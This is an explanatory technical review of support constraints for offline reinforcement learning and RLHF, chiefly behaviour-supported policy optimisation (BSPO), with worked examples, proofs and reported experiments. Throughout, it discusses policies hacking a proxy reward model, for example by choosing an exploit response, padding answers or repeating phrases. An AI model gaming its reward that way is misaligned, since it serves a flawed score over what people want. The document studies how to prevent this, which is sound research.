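Some methods described as support constraints still favour common actions. One of them, SPOT, uses the penalty −λ log b(a|s). An action that makes up 1% of the data costs 4.5λ more than one that makes up 90%, although both are in the data. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace this with a step. Their policy maximises

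E[Q(s, a)] − λ P(b(a|s) ≤ ε)

where P is the probability that the policy chooses an action outside the support. Every forbidden action has the same cost, and every allowed action is free.

One test used a grid with only two actions, right and down, where one wrong move ends the attempt. The behaviour policy chose the correct action less and less often as it approached the goal. A BRAC policy showed the same decline, and SPOT failed where the wrong action had become much more common. On nine standard robot datasets, the step penalty had a total score of 818.2, against 773.0 for SPOT. Its lead was smaller on six maze datasets, where it scored 374.3 against SPOT's 359.6, and a method that avoids unseen actions altogether scored 378.6.

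The step penalty also made the threshold ε more important to tune than λ. Once λ was large enough to keep the policy inside the support, increasing it made little difference. A low ε admitted rare actions with unreliable values, and a high one excluded good actions. Errors in the estimate of b also became more serious, because a small error near the threshold can turn the whole penalty on or off. The method did well with a diffusion model as the estimator but poorly on many datasets with a weaker one.

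Support and distribution constraints can also be points on a single scale. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive a family of policies of the form

π(a|s) ∝ b(a|s)^k exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

At k = 1, the formula gives the optimum under KL regularisation towards the behaviour policy. A large k makes the policy imitate the most common actions. At k = 0, the frequencies in the data no longer matter. The formula alone would then allow any action, but training uses only recorded actions, which keeps the policy within the behaviour policy's support.

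The algorithm adjusts k during training. It often raised k early on, when the critic's estimates were poor, and lowered it later. In six comparisons, adjusting k did better than fixing it at 0, 1 or a large value. The method's total score on the nine robot datasets was 802.7, higher than SPOT's but lower than the step penalty's. These results do not show that an adjustable constraint is better than a pure support constraint. On a newer benchmark with sparser data, the adjustable method scored 512.2 in total, against 448.6 for the best alternative tested.

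### A support constraint on the three-response example

Suppose the exploit in the three-response example never occurs in the reward model's training data, while the plain and better responses do. A support constraint then forbids the exploit. Of the two remaining responses, the better one has the higher proxy reward, and the policy can give it every time. The true reward is then 1, compared with at most 0.31 under a KL penalty and 0.81 under a chi-squared penalty.

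Part of this gain comes from comparing the policy with the reward data. The earlier penalties compared it with the reference policy, which gives the exploit a probability of 0.1%. A KL penalty measured from the reward data would also exclude the exploit if its probability there were zero, because the divergence would be infinite. That penalty would still make the policy give the better response less often, though only slightly if λ were small.

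Now suppose the exploit makes up 0.1% of the reward data and the reward model still gives it a score of 10, perhaps because it also fooled the people who compared the responses. A constraint that allows every response in the data allows the exploit too, so the policy moves entirely to it, for a true reward of −5. Staying close to the frequencies in the data would help. With λ = 1 in the formula of Han and colleagues, the exploit's probability is almost 100% at k = 0, 94% at k = 1 and 3% at k = 2.

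### Why support needs a threshold

A neural language model gives every token a nonzero probability. If a developer estimates b with such a model, every token satisfies b(a|s) > 0, so the condition excludes nothing. The constraint needs a threshold above zero, and the choice of threshold determines what counts as being in the data.

Suppose the estimated b gives the missing exploit a probability of one in a million. A threshold of one in ten thousand excludes it and leaves the better response available. A KL penalty measured from the same estimate is less reliable, because the exploit's probability rises from 1.4% at λ = 1 to more than 99% at λ = 0.5. However, if an excellent response were as rare in the data as an exploit, any value of ε would allow both or forbid both.

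For long texts, the threshold has to apply to individual tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so a useful threshold on whole responses would forbid nearly everything. But a threshold on tokens can allow very strange responses. If ε is just below 1%, a policy could write 100 tokens that each have a probability of 1%. Every token would be allowed, although the whole response would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰.

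Offline reinforcement learning usually benefits from combining good parts of different recordings, which Prudencio and colleagues describe as one of its main attractions. In a maze, a new route made of recorded steps is safe if the record shows where each step leads. But a reward model scores the whole response, and a new combination of recorded parts may be unlike anything it was trained on.

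## How behaviour-supported policy optimisation works

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) applies a support constraint to RLHF. Dai and colleagues estimate which tokens the reward model's training data support in each context. During reinforcement learning, they give every other token the lowest possible value, so the policy should learn to avoid it even if the reward model would score the resulting response highly. The method does not penalise supported tokens for being rare.

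Both parts of the method have precedents in offline reinforcement learning. Using a behaviour policy to define support follows work such as SPOT, which Wu, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mao and colleagues lowered the values of unsupported actions, updated all others in the usual way, and proved similar guarantees. BSPO adds a way to estimate the support of a reward model's data and builds the constraint into PPO.

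### A reward model that also predicts the next token

A support constraint requires an estimate of b(a|s), the probability that token a follows text s in the reward data. A language model fitted to the recorded responses can provide this estimate because it can generalise to texts that are not in the data. After a dozen or so tokens, almost every text in a preference dataset is unique, so only one next token has ever followed it. A constraint based on simple counts would therefore let the policy do little more than copy recorded responses, and it would allow no response to a new prompt.

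Dai and colleagues obtain this model from the reward model itself. In an ordinary reward model, a score layer replaces the language-model head, the layer that predicts the next token. Their version, ScoreLM, has both layers. It uses the same internal representation of a text to produce one score for the whole response and a probability distribution for the next token at every position.

For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the training loss is

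−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − α × (average of log b(a|s))

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over the tokens of the responses in the dataset. Rejected responses count as much as preferred ones because b is meant to describe everything the reward model learned from.

The weight α on the supervised loss is 0.01. If the preference loss is 0.5 and the average log-probability of a token is −2, the supervised loss adds only 0.02 to the total. ScoreLM ranked test responses about as accurately as a standard reward model at all three sizes Dai and colleagues tried. They expect the supervised loss to help the reward model generalise, because it preserves the network's language ability. Using one network for both jobs adds almost no memory or computing time to PPO.

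Unlike many other detection methods, this approach needs no examples of unfamiliar responses. However, the language model's original training strongly influences b, so b may give a high probability to fluent text of a kind that no one compared. The reward model's score for such text may still be unreliable.

### The lowest value for an unsupported token

A token a is supported in state s if b(a|s) > 0. One unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. Dai and colleagues reason that every token after that continues a text unlike the reward data, so errors in the score accumulate.

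Reinforcement learning usually calculates token values with the Bellman operator, a rule that updates each value using the values of the tokens that might follow:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for this token, s′ is the text with the token added, and the average is over the tokens a′ that the policy might choose next. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the average proxy reward that each token leads to. BSPO's behaviour-supported Bellman operator keeps this rule for tokens with b(a|s) > 0. For all others it uses

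Q(s, a) ← Q_min, where Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ)

Q_min is the return from receiving the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step forever. With r_min = −10 and γ = 0.99, it is −1,000.

In BRAC's terms, this is a value penalty, so it also affects earlier choices. Suppose a policy's responses score 5 on average, and each of the next 300 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported. The policy will then write at least one unsupported token about 26% of the time. With a minimum value of −15 and no discounting, the value of the current text falls from 5 to about −0.2. A supported token is therefore worth less if it leads to text where the policy often departs from the data.

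### One step with three tokens

Suppose the policy is choosing between three tokens, and the reward data do not support token C. The minimum value is −15, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

| Token | Policy's probability | Estimated return | Ordinary advantage | Value in BSPO | Advantage in BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | −1.1 | 2 | +1.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | −0.1 | 3 | +2.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | +5.9 | −15 | −15.7 |

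The ordinary value of the state is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.1. Token C has an advantage of 9 − 3.1 = 5.9, so PPO would make it more likely. With C's value set to −15, the state's value falls to 0.7 and C's advantage becomes −15.7, so training makes C less likely.

The lower state value also gives A a positive advantage, although B is better. If the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same, A's advantage turns negative once C's probability falls below about 2.5%. When C's probability reaches zero, the state value is 2.44, A's advantage is −0.44 and B's is +0.56. Training then moves the policy towards B.

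Any value below 3 for token C would make B the best choice here. BSPO uses the minimum because the same number has to be low enough in every state, including those where all the supported tokens lead to poor responses.

BSPO avoids C whether or not its estimated return of 9 is correct. If the estimate is correct, avoiding C lowers the return by 6 points. In offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a method that classifies unfamiliar actions as beneficial or detrimental and treats the two groups differently. The actions it classed as beneficial had higher estimated values, but those estimates came from the method's own critic, which could also be wrong about unfamiliar actions.

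### Why the values settle and the policy improves

Dai and colleagues first prove that the new operator is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of value estimates closer together. After one update, both sets assign Q_min to an unsupported token, so they agree exactly. For a supported token, both sets use the same reward and differ only in their averages over later values, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ. With γ = 0.9, a disagreement of 10 points falls to at most 9, then 8.1, and continues toward zero. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same final values from any starting estimates.

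The proof requires γ to be below 1, but RLHF often uses γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the score of a 300-token response would be discounted to about 5% of its value at the first token. With γ = 1, the formula for Q_min divides by zero. The conclusion still holds for text because responses have a maximum length, so one can fix the values after the last token and work backwards, using any sufficiently low finite number as the minimum.

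An unsupported token's final value is always Q_min. A supported token's final value lies between Q_min and its ordinary value, because the only change is that some later values may be lower.

BSPO leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged if the policy never writes unsupported tokens, because Q_min then has no weight in any average over later tokens. While the policy still writes unsupported tokens, BSPO also lowers the values of supported tokens that precede them, as in the 300-token example.

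The remaining theorems concern an idealised update in which the new policy always chooses the token with the highest value. Unsupported tokens are valued at Q_min and no supported token is valued lower, so the highest value belongs to a supported token unless every supported token is also worth Q_min. A slightly lower minimum would rule out that tie. After one update, the policy therefore generates only supported tokens.

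From then on, each update leaves the policy's average proxy reward the same or higher. The change in average reward depends on the old policy's advantages, averaged over the texts and tokens that the new policy produces. These advantages are never negative, because the new policy always picks the token with the highest value under the old policy. Once no supported token has a higher value than the policy's current choice for any text, the policy is the best of the supported policies.

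The guarantee does not cover the first update, which may lower the proxy reward by removing unsupported tokens. In the three-token example, the original policy earns 3.1 on average, while always choosing B earns 3.

Dai and colleagues state a stronger result, that the proxy reward rises strictly at every update until the policy is optimal. Their proof assumes that the policy has some chance of reaching every possible text. A policy that always chooses its highest-valued token violates this assumption because it produces only one response to each prompt. Its reward can stay flat for several updates while values improve for other texts, and training that updates values only for the texts the policy reaches could stop at an inferior response. Actual training explores to some extent because it samples tokens at random, but it can reach only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

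### Best under the proxy reward

In these proofs, the reward r is the reward model's score. BSPO's optimum is therefore the supported policy with the highest proxy reward, and the theorems give no guarantee about the true reward.

Suppose a prompt has two supported responses. The first has a proxy reward and a true reward of 4, while the second has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 1. Under the theorem, moving from the first to the second is an improvement, although the true reward falls by 3. Dai and colleagues treat such mistakes in learning preferences as a separate problem.

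The paper also leaves unfamiliar prompts to future work. If no one compared responses on a subject, the reward model may have no reliable basis for judging answers about it. ScoreLM will still predict likely next tokens, so every token in a fluent answer may count as supported.

The theoretically optimal policy also has no variety, because it always gives the response with the highest proxy reward. If asked for a short poem, it would write the same one every time. Preserving variety was one of the original reasons for the KL penalty, and BSPO's support constraint does not do this.

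### Moving the penalty to the value of a text

The value network in PPO estimates V(s), a single number for each text. Estimating Q(s, a) would require a number for every token in the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues therefore rewrite their operator in terms of V, which they found more stable.

Adding a token to a text always produces the same new text, so

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′)

If token a is unsupported, they set

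V(s′) = (Q_min − r(s, a)) / γ

Substituting this into the equation gives Q(s, a) = Q_min, as required. After a supported token, V(s′) follows the ordinary Bellman rule. Dai and colleagues prove that this version is also a contraction and gives the same token values.

The change works because the text so far includes the last token, so the algorithm can always check whether that token was supported. In a robot task, supported and unsupported actions could lead to the same position, and a single value for that position would have to cover both cases.

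### The training loop

ScoreLM stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Each round of BSPO then has six steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses.
2. ScoreLM scores each response. The score is the reward for the last token, and the other tokens receive zero, apart from an optional KL penalty.
3. PPO uses these rewards and the value network's predictions to estimate each token's advantage.
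4. PPO updates the policy with its usual clipped objective.
5. For each partial response, the algorithm checks the probability of its last token under b. If the token is supported, the value network's target is the reward for the next token plus γ times the predicted value of the text that follows. If the token is unsupported, the target is the minimum value.
6. The value network trains to reduce its squared error on these targets.

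BSPO applies its penalty only in step 5, so the policy update in step 4 still uses an unsupported response's full score. The penalty affects the policy only once the value network has learned to predict low values after unsupported tokens.

The pseudo-code also leaves the last token unchecked, because it sets value targets for the prompt and each partial response but not for the finished response. That token is usually a marker that ends the response, so the policy can stop where no recorded response stops and still not receive the minimum value.

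### How the advantage estimate passes on the penalty

Step 3 uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines the value network's predictions with the rewards that the policy actually received. For the token at position t, it first calculates

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is how much better or worse things look after the token than before it. The advantage estimate then adds the corresponding differences for later tokens, with steadily smaller weights:

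A_t = δ_t + γη δ_{t+1} + (γη)² δ_{t+2} + …

The decay parameter η lies between 0 and 1. It is usually written λ, but here λ is the penalty weight. The estimate relies on the predicted value of the next text when η = 0 and on the rewards that followed when η = 1.

If the token at position t is unsupported, BSPO's penalty is in V(s_{t+1}). This value appears twice in the sum. It has a weight of γ in δ_t, and a weight of −γη through δ_{t+1}. Its total weight is therefore

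γ − γη = γ(1 − η)

With η = 1, the two terms cancel, so the estimated advantage of the unsupported token does not include its own penalty.

The three-token example shows the effect. Suppose the policy writes token C, every later token is supported, and the finished response scores 9. With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, the value is 0.7 before C, −15 just after C, and 9 after the next token. C therefore brings a drop of 15.7, and the next token brings a rise of 24. C's estimated advantage is

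−15.7 + 24η

Token B's advantage is 2.3 for every η, because the value after B matches the score that follows.

| η | Advantage of C | Lead of C over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.7 | −18.0 |
| 0.5 | −3.7 | −6.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |

The lead is the more useful comparison because changing the advantages of all tokens in a state by the same amount does not affect the average policy update, although it can make individual updates noisier. Ordinary PPO gives C a lead of 6 points. BSPO reduces that lead by only 1.2 points at η = 0.95, a common setting, and not at all at η = 1.

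This problem comes from using state values. In the original operator, only C's own value is low, and the text after C keeps its ordinary value. In the rewritten version, the text after C has a value of −15, so the next token appears to bring a large improvement. Generalised advantage estimation passes much of that apparent improvement back to C. Only η = 0 reproduces the theory's advantages exactly, but it makes training depend entirely on the value network's predictions.

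More of the penalty reaches the policy when several unsupported tokens occur in a row, because the recovery comes later. If C begins a run of n unsupported tokens, its advantage is

−15.7 + 24ηⁿ

At η = 0.95, a run of six tokens is enough to make C's advantage lower than B's. With 20 tokens, C's advantage is about −7.1. A real value network may also not recover fully after a single supported token, because neighbouring texts are almost identical, which would extend the penalty.

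These effects may help explain why unsupported tokens stayed rare in Dai and colleagues' BSPO runs. Their published settings do not include γ or η, so it is unclear how much of each penalty reached the policy. Anyone reproducing the method would need to choose η carefully.

### The threshold, the minimum value and the KL term

Because a neural network never gives a token zero probability, the code counts a token as supported only if b(a|s) > 0.0001. The proofs still hold because they need only a fixed division between supported and unsupported tokens.

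A threshold of 0.0001 can exclude tokens that appear in the data, such as an unusual name. If 1% of the tokens in recorded responses fell below the threshold, about 95% of the 300-token responses would contain at least one. The algorithm would treat most of these responses as unsupported, even though the reward model had trained on them.

The two models must also split text into tokens the same way, or the algorithm needs a way to convert between the two sets of tokens. Dai and colleagues' smallest ScoreLM starts from GPT-2-large, whose vocabulary differs from that of the policy, Alpaca-7B.

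Dai and colleagues' code sets the minimum value to −15, much closer to zero than the formula for Q_min suggests. Only the last token earns a reward in RLHF, so without a KL penalty no text can have a value below the smaller of zero and r_min. Any number below this limit is therefore sufficient, and −15 is low enough if scores never fall below −10.

The right minimum value for unsupported tokens depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If a developer subtracted 20 points from every score, a response that used to score 3 would score −17, and a minimum of −15 would rank unsupported tokens above it. The developer would have to lower the minimum as well.

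The pseudo-code also keeps a KL penalty as an option, because it is compatible with the support constraint. If its weight λ is above zero, the optimum is no longer simply the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. It follows the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, but only supported responses can have any probability:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Combining the two can work better than a KL penalty alone. In the three-response example, suppose the reward data do not support the exploit. With λ = 1, the policy gives the better response 54% of the time and the plain one 46%, for a true reward of 0.54. With a KL penalty alone, the true reward is at most 0.31. A smaller λ would bring the true reward closer to 1, and the exploit would still be excluded.

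If the exploit were supported, only the KL penalty would discourage it. The published settings omit the value of λ, so they do not show how much the KL penalty contributed in runs that used it.

### Supported tokens can make an unsupported kind of response

BSPO checks tokens one at a time, so a response can pass every check and still be extremely unlikely as a whole. The table compares three 100-token responses.

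| Probabilities of the tokens under b | Log-probability of the response | Result with a threshold of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −69 | Supported |
| 99 at 0.5 and one at 0.00005 | −79 | Unsupported |
| All 0.001 | −691 | Supported |

Every token in the last response has ten times the probability it needs to pass. Yet the response is far less typical of the data than the second one, which fails because of one rare token.

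A policy can produce an unfamiliar response without choosing such rare tokens. Suppose each sentence in a recorded answer has a 20% chance of being the last. Continuing is then always well supported, but the chance of continuing 50 times in a row is only about one in 70,000. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy can keep adding sentences without writing an unsupported token.

Repetition creates a similar problem. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model often gives a high probability to repeating it. Because the check uses the text the policy has already written, a strange continuation can look normal after a strange beginning.

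With 50 supported tokens at each position, about 10¹⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens would also pass, whereas Dai and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on about 30,000 comparisons. The winner's curse therefore still applies within the supported responses, because optimisation can search for those the reward model overrates most.

Dai and colleagues have evidence that checking individual tokens is useful. In each of three ordinary PPO runs with different random seeds, the proxy reward model was 58% to 62% accurate on unsupported responses and 72% to 76% accurate on supported ones. But the policies in those runs were not trained to avoid unsupported tokens. BSPO specifically trains the policy to find supported responses with high scores, so the reward model may be less accurate on the responses the policy finds.

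## Tests of behaviour-supported policy optimisation

Dai and colleagues presented BSPO at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2025. In their experiments, the true reward kept rising under BSPO but fell under most of the alternatives. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of the method and got mixed results.

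### The main experiment

The main experiment uses the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3. Dai and colleagues trained it on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many language models. They then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, a chatbot from 2023.

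Most responses in UltraFeedback came from models other than Alpaca-7B, so distance from Alpaca-7B is a poor guide to what the proxy has learned. This setup favours a method that models the reward data directly.

The five baselines were PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with a KL penalty at each token, constrained PPO, and two rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of four reward models. The baselines with a single reward model used the same ScoreLM scores as BSPO, so any advantage BSPO had over them came from how it used the scores.

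Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to stop the proxy reward at the point where over-optimisation begins. Dai and colleagues located that point by running plain PPO several times and noting the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked. They took the most cautious value as a target. The algorithm then looks for the policy closest to the reference policy whose average proxy reward equals the target. Each update uses a mixture of two advantages,

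(1 − μ) A_KL + μ A_reward

where A_KL rewards staying near the reference policy and A_reward comes from the proxy. The weight μ rises while the proxy reward is below the target and falls while it is above.

For μ between 0 and 1, this is a KL penalty with λ = (1 − μ)/μ, so the method amounts to an automatic search for λ and has the same weakness as the KL penalty. In the three-response example, suppose the target is an average proxy reward of 1. A policy that always gives the better response would reach the target and have a true reward of 1. But the policy that reaches it while staying closest to the reference policy, with λ at about 2.3, gives the exploit 6% of the time and has a true reward of only 0.06.

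In the experiments, the constrained PPO baseline held the proxy reward near the target, but the gold reward kept changing and training was unstable. The baseline had these problems even though its target was chosen using the gold model, which BSPO does not need.

### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

BSPO assumes that the reward model makes more mistakes on responses containing unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues tested this in three plain PPO runs with different random seeds. The table shows how often the proxy agreed with the gold model when comparing a response with the initial model's answer.

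| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

The gap appeared in every run, and the proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on held-out comparisons. Lack of support is therefore a useful warning sign of errors. Showing that it causes them is harder, because supported and unsupported responses probably differed in other ways.

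One difference between supported and unsupported responses is that the unsupported ones came disproportionately from late in each run. By then PPO had spent longer selecting for high proxy scores, and the winner's curse would lower the proxy's accuracy even if every token were supported. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would remove this difference.

Response length is another possible confounder. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a response of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing an unsupported token, and a response of 500 tokens has about a 39% chance. Plain PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length during training. The unsupported group therefore probably contained more long responses, which a reward model may overrate for their length alone.

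The accuracy figures also partly reflect the quality of the responses. Late in training, the proxy probably scores the trained policy's response above the initial model's in nearly every pair. Its accuracy is then roughly the share of pairs in which the gold model does the same. A figure of 58% could mean that the trained policy's responses were only slightly better than the initial model's, and it would be weak evidence about whether the proxy can rank two unsupported responses.

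BSPO provides a more direct test, because it changes how often the policy writes unsupported tokens. However, Dai and colleagues do not report a control that applies the same penalty to tokens that are rare under Alpaca-7B. If the gold reward improved just as much with that control, the benefit would come from avoiding rare tokens in general, and the reward data would matter less than the theory implies.

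### Gold reward and unsupported tokens during training

With all three proxies, the proxy and gold rewards both rose throughout training under BSPO, and BSPO reached the highest gold reward. Most of the baselines over-optimised. With the 2.7-billion-parameter proxy, the final BSPO policy also had the highest win rate against Alpaca-7B.

Dai and colleagues counted the unsupported tokens in each response as training progressed. The average rose sharply under the other methods as over-optimisation set in, but stayed low under BSPO. Since BSPO penalises exactly these tokens, the low count mainly confirms that enough of the penalty reached the policy. This was not certain, because the advantage estimate can cancel the penalty.

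Unsupported tokens and over-optimisation rise together, which fits the theory, but they would also do so if both simply resulted from moving further from the starting policy.

### Distance from the starting policy

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, changing the weight of a KL penalty moved a policy along a single curve of gold reward against distance. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with KL penalties of several weights to see whether BSPO changes the curve. In the KL runs, gold reward began to fall while the policy was still fairly close to Alpaca-7B, whereas with BSPO it kept rising at larger distances.

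They attribute this to the shape of the region where the proxy is reliable. A KL penalty allows the policy to move up to some distance in every direction. If the reward data cover some directions well and others badly, a limit tight enough for the badly covered directions is too tight for the rest. BSPO can move further in the well-covered directions.

The runs by Wang and colleagues with PPO and GRPO showed that distance alone is not a benefit. The evidence for BSPO is that its gold reward also went higher. Both sides of this comparison used PPO, so a difference between algorithms is a less likely explanation.

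A gold reward that is still rising when training ends could fall later. BSPO still allows the policy to search among supported responses for those the proxy scores too highly, and that search may take longer than one that includes unsupported responses. Running BSPO until the proxy reward levelled off, and well beyond, would help to show whether the method prevents a fall in gold reward or only delays it.

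### A test with GPT-4o as the judge

Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels, and it ranked 82.94% of test pairs correctly. They then trained policies with plain PPO, BSPO and the worst-case ensemble rule, which uses the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble. GPT-4o, standing in for human judges, compared the policies after 79 and 158 training steps.

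The researchers calculated Elo ratings from these comparisons. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of about 64%.

| Policy | Steps | Elo | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 1178 | – |
| Plain PPO | 79 | 1182 | 50.8% |
| Plain PPO | 158 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 79 | 1202 | 53.2% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 158 | 1195 | 51.8% |
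| BSPO | 79 | 1225 | 57.5% |
| BSPO | 158 | 1254 | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method whose rating rose between the two checkpoints. At 158 steps it beat plain PPO in 63.1% of comparisons and the worst-case ensemble in 56.8%.

Most of the published win rates are multiples of 1/504, which is what 252 prompts would produce if a tie counted as half a win. With that many prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. BSPO's improvement on the starting policy is well outside that margin, and its lead over the ensemble is only just outside it. PPO's fall from 50.8% to 46.8% between the two checkpoints could easily be chance, though Dai and colleagues call it a "severe decline".

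The test is evidence that BSPO works better than training with no penalty. It did not include PPO with a KL penalty, the method developers most often use, so it does not show whether BSPO would beat that method.

### Label noise, length and other settings

To imitate inconsistent human judges, Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise to the training data of the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Every method reached a lower gold reward than before, but BSPO still did best and its gold reward did not collapse.

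Random noise is a fairly mild test. If people prefer one response 90% of the time and 15% of the labels are flipped at random, that response still wins 78% of the recorded comparisons, so the proxy can learn the right order with enough data. A consistent bias, such as a preference for confident but false answers, would be a harder test because the proxy would learn the wrong order.

The methods also produced responses of very different lengths. Plain PPO and the ensemble rule that penalises disagreement between reward models drifted towards the maximum length. The KL penalty and the worst-case ensemble gave shorter responses, constrained PPO's varied unpredictably in length, and BSPO's were intermediate. BSPO has no explicit length control, but each extra token could be an unsupported one, which may discourage padding. Some of its advantage over plain PPO could therefore come from shorter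 answers, and comparing responses of equal length would show how much.

Results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback. Dai and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy on 20,000 relabelled comparisons from it, which was less accurate than the proxy trained on UltraFeedback. Over-optimisation began earlier under plain PPO and the worst-case ensemble, and only BSPO's gold reward rose throughout.

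BSPO was not very sensitive to its two main settings, the threshold and the minimum value. Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all worked well. Progress was slower at 10⁻³, which probably excludes ordinary tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, which may admit unfamiliar ones. When the lowest reward was −10, minimum values of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar training curves. The hundredfold range of workable thresholds is useful in practice because a developer without a gold model has no easy way to choose one. The best range may differ for another dataset or vocabulary.

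### Win rates against DPO

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO and with RPO, which adds a supervised term to DPO. The table gives the win rates of DPO and RPO.

| Method | Against Alpaca-7B | Against plain PPO | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| RPO | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

BSPO beat DPO and RPO by a wide margin, but much of that margin may not come from its support constraint. BSPO uses reinforcement learning, which lets the policy try new responses and have them scored, while DPO and RPO learn only from a fixed set. Dai and colleagues themselves attribute the result mainly to this difference. Adding PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty to the comparison would have separated the benefit of exploration from that of the constraint.

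### An outside re-implementation

Ono and colleagues compared BSPO with their own method, which reduces the influence of responses whose advantage could change sign if the reward model changed slightly. They found no public code for BSPO, so they implemented it from the paper's description.

The researchers trained policies with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, to summarise Reddit posts or follow AlpacaFarm instructions. Each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy and learned from pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels for the two smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied them for the larger ones. The researchers tried BSPO thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and kept the best.

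The main baseline was Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty. Dr.GRPO is a form of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with standard deviations where the researchers ran three seeds.

| Task | Policy | Starting policy | Dr.GRPO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% ± 0.2 | 21.0% ± 5.4 | 40.4% ± 1.2 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% ± 0.3 | 66.9% ± 3.1 | 78.3% ± 0.7 |
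| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% ± 0.4 | 63.6% ± 6.5 | 50.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% ± 0.4 | 89.9% ± 2.3 | 63.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% ± 0.7 | 26.9% ± 5.1 | 31.3% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% ± 0.6 | 42.3% ± 4.0 | 43.8% |

On summarisation with the two smaller policies, BSPO clearly beat Dr.GRPO, even though Ono and colleagues had tuned Dr.GRPO's KL weight over six values. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, BSPO beat every other method they tested, including their own. These are the strongest independent results in BSPO's favour, and they varied little between seeds, which suggests that they are reliable.

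The order reversed with the larger policies. BSPO trailed Dr.GRPO by 14 points with Pythia 2.8B and by 27 points with Qwen2.5 3B, although the researchers had not tuned the KL weight for these sizes. Each BSPO figure comes from a single seed, but the seed variation seen elsewhere in the table is too small to explain a 27-point gap. On AlpacaFarm, training with BSPO made the policy worse than its starting point at both sizes. This contradicts Dai and colleagues, who found steady improvement on the same collection of instructions with different models.

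One possible reason is the quality of the proxy. Ono and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia proxy lost accuracy much faster during training than the 2.8-billion-parameter one. A constraint helps less when the proxy stays accurate, and it still rules out some good responses. But the larger policies also had a different gold model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

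Another possible reason is that the supervised fine-tuned model wrote every response in the reward data here, so staying near the model also meant staying near the data. Much of BSPO's theoretical advantage over a KL penalty comes from cases where the model's responses differ from those in the data, as they did in the experiments with UltraFeedback.

Errors in the re-implementation could also have contributed, since the published settings for BSPO omit the decay parameter η. Ono and colleagues do not report how many unsupported tokens their BSPO policies generated, so it is unclear whether the constraint took effect.

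Two sample responses show that a policy can fail by repeating ordinary words. When asked for seven iconic locations in Colorado, the BSPO policy listed "Denver, Colorado" four times, and the gold model scored the answer far below Dr.GRPO's. A summary by the 1-billion-parameter BSPO policy ended with near-identical requests for advice. Repeating a common phrase may require no unsupported tokens, but two examples are too few to show how common the problem was.

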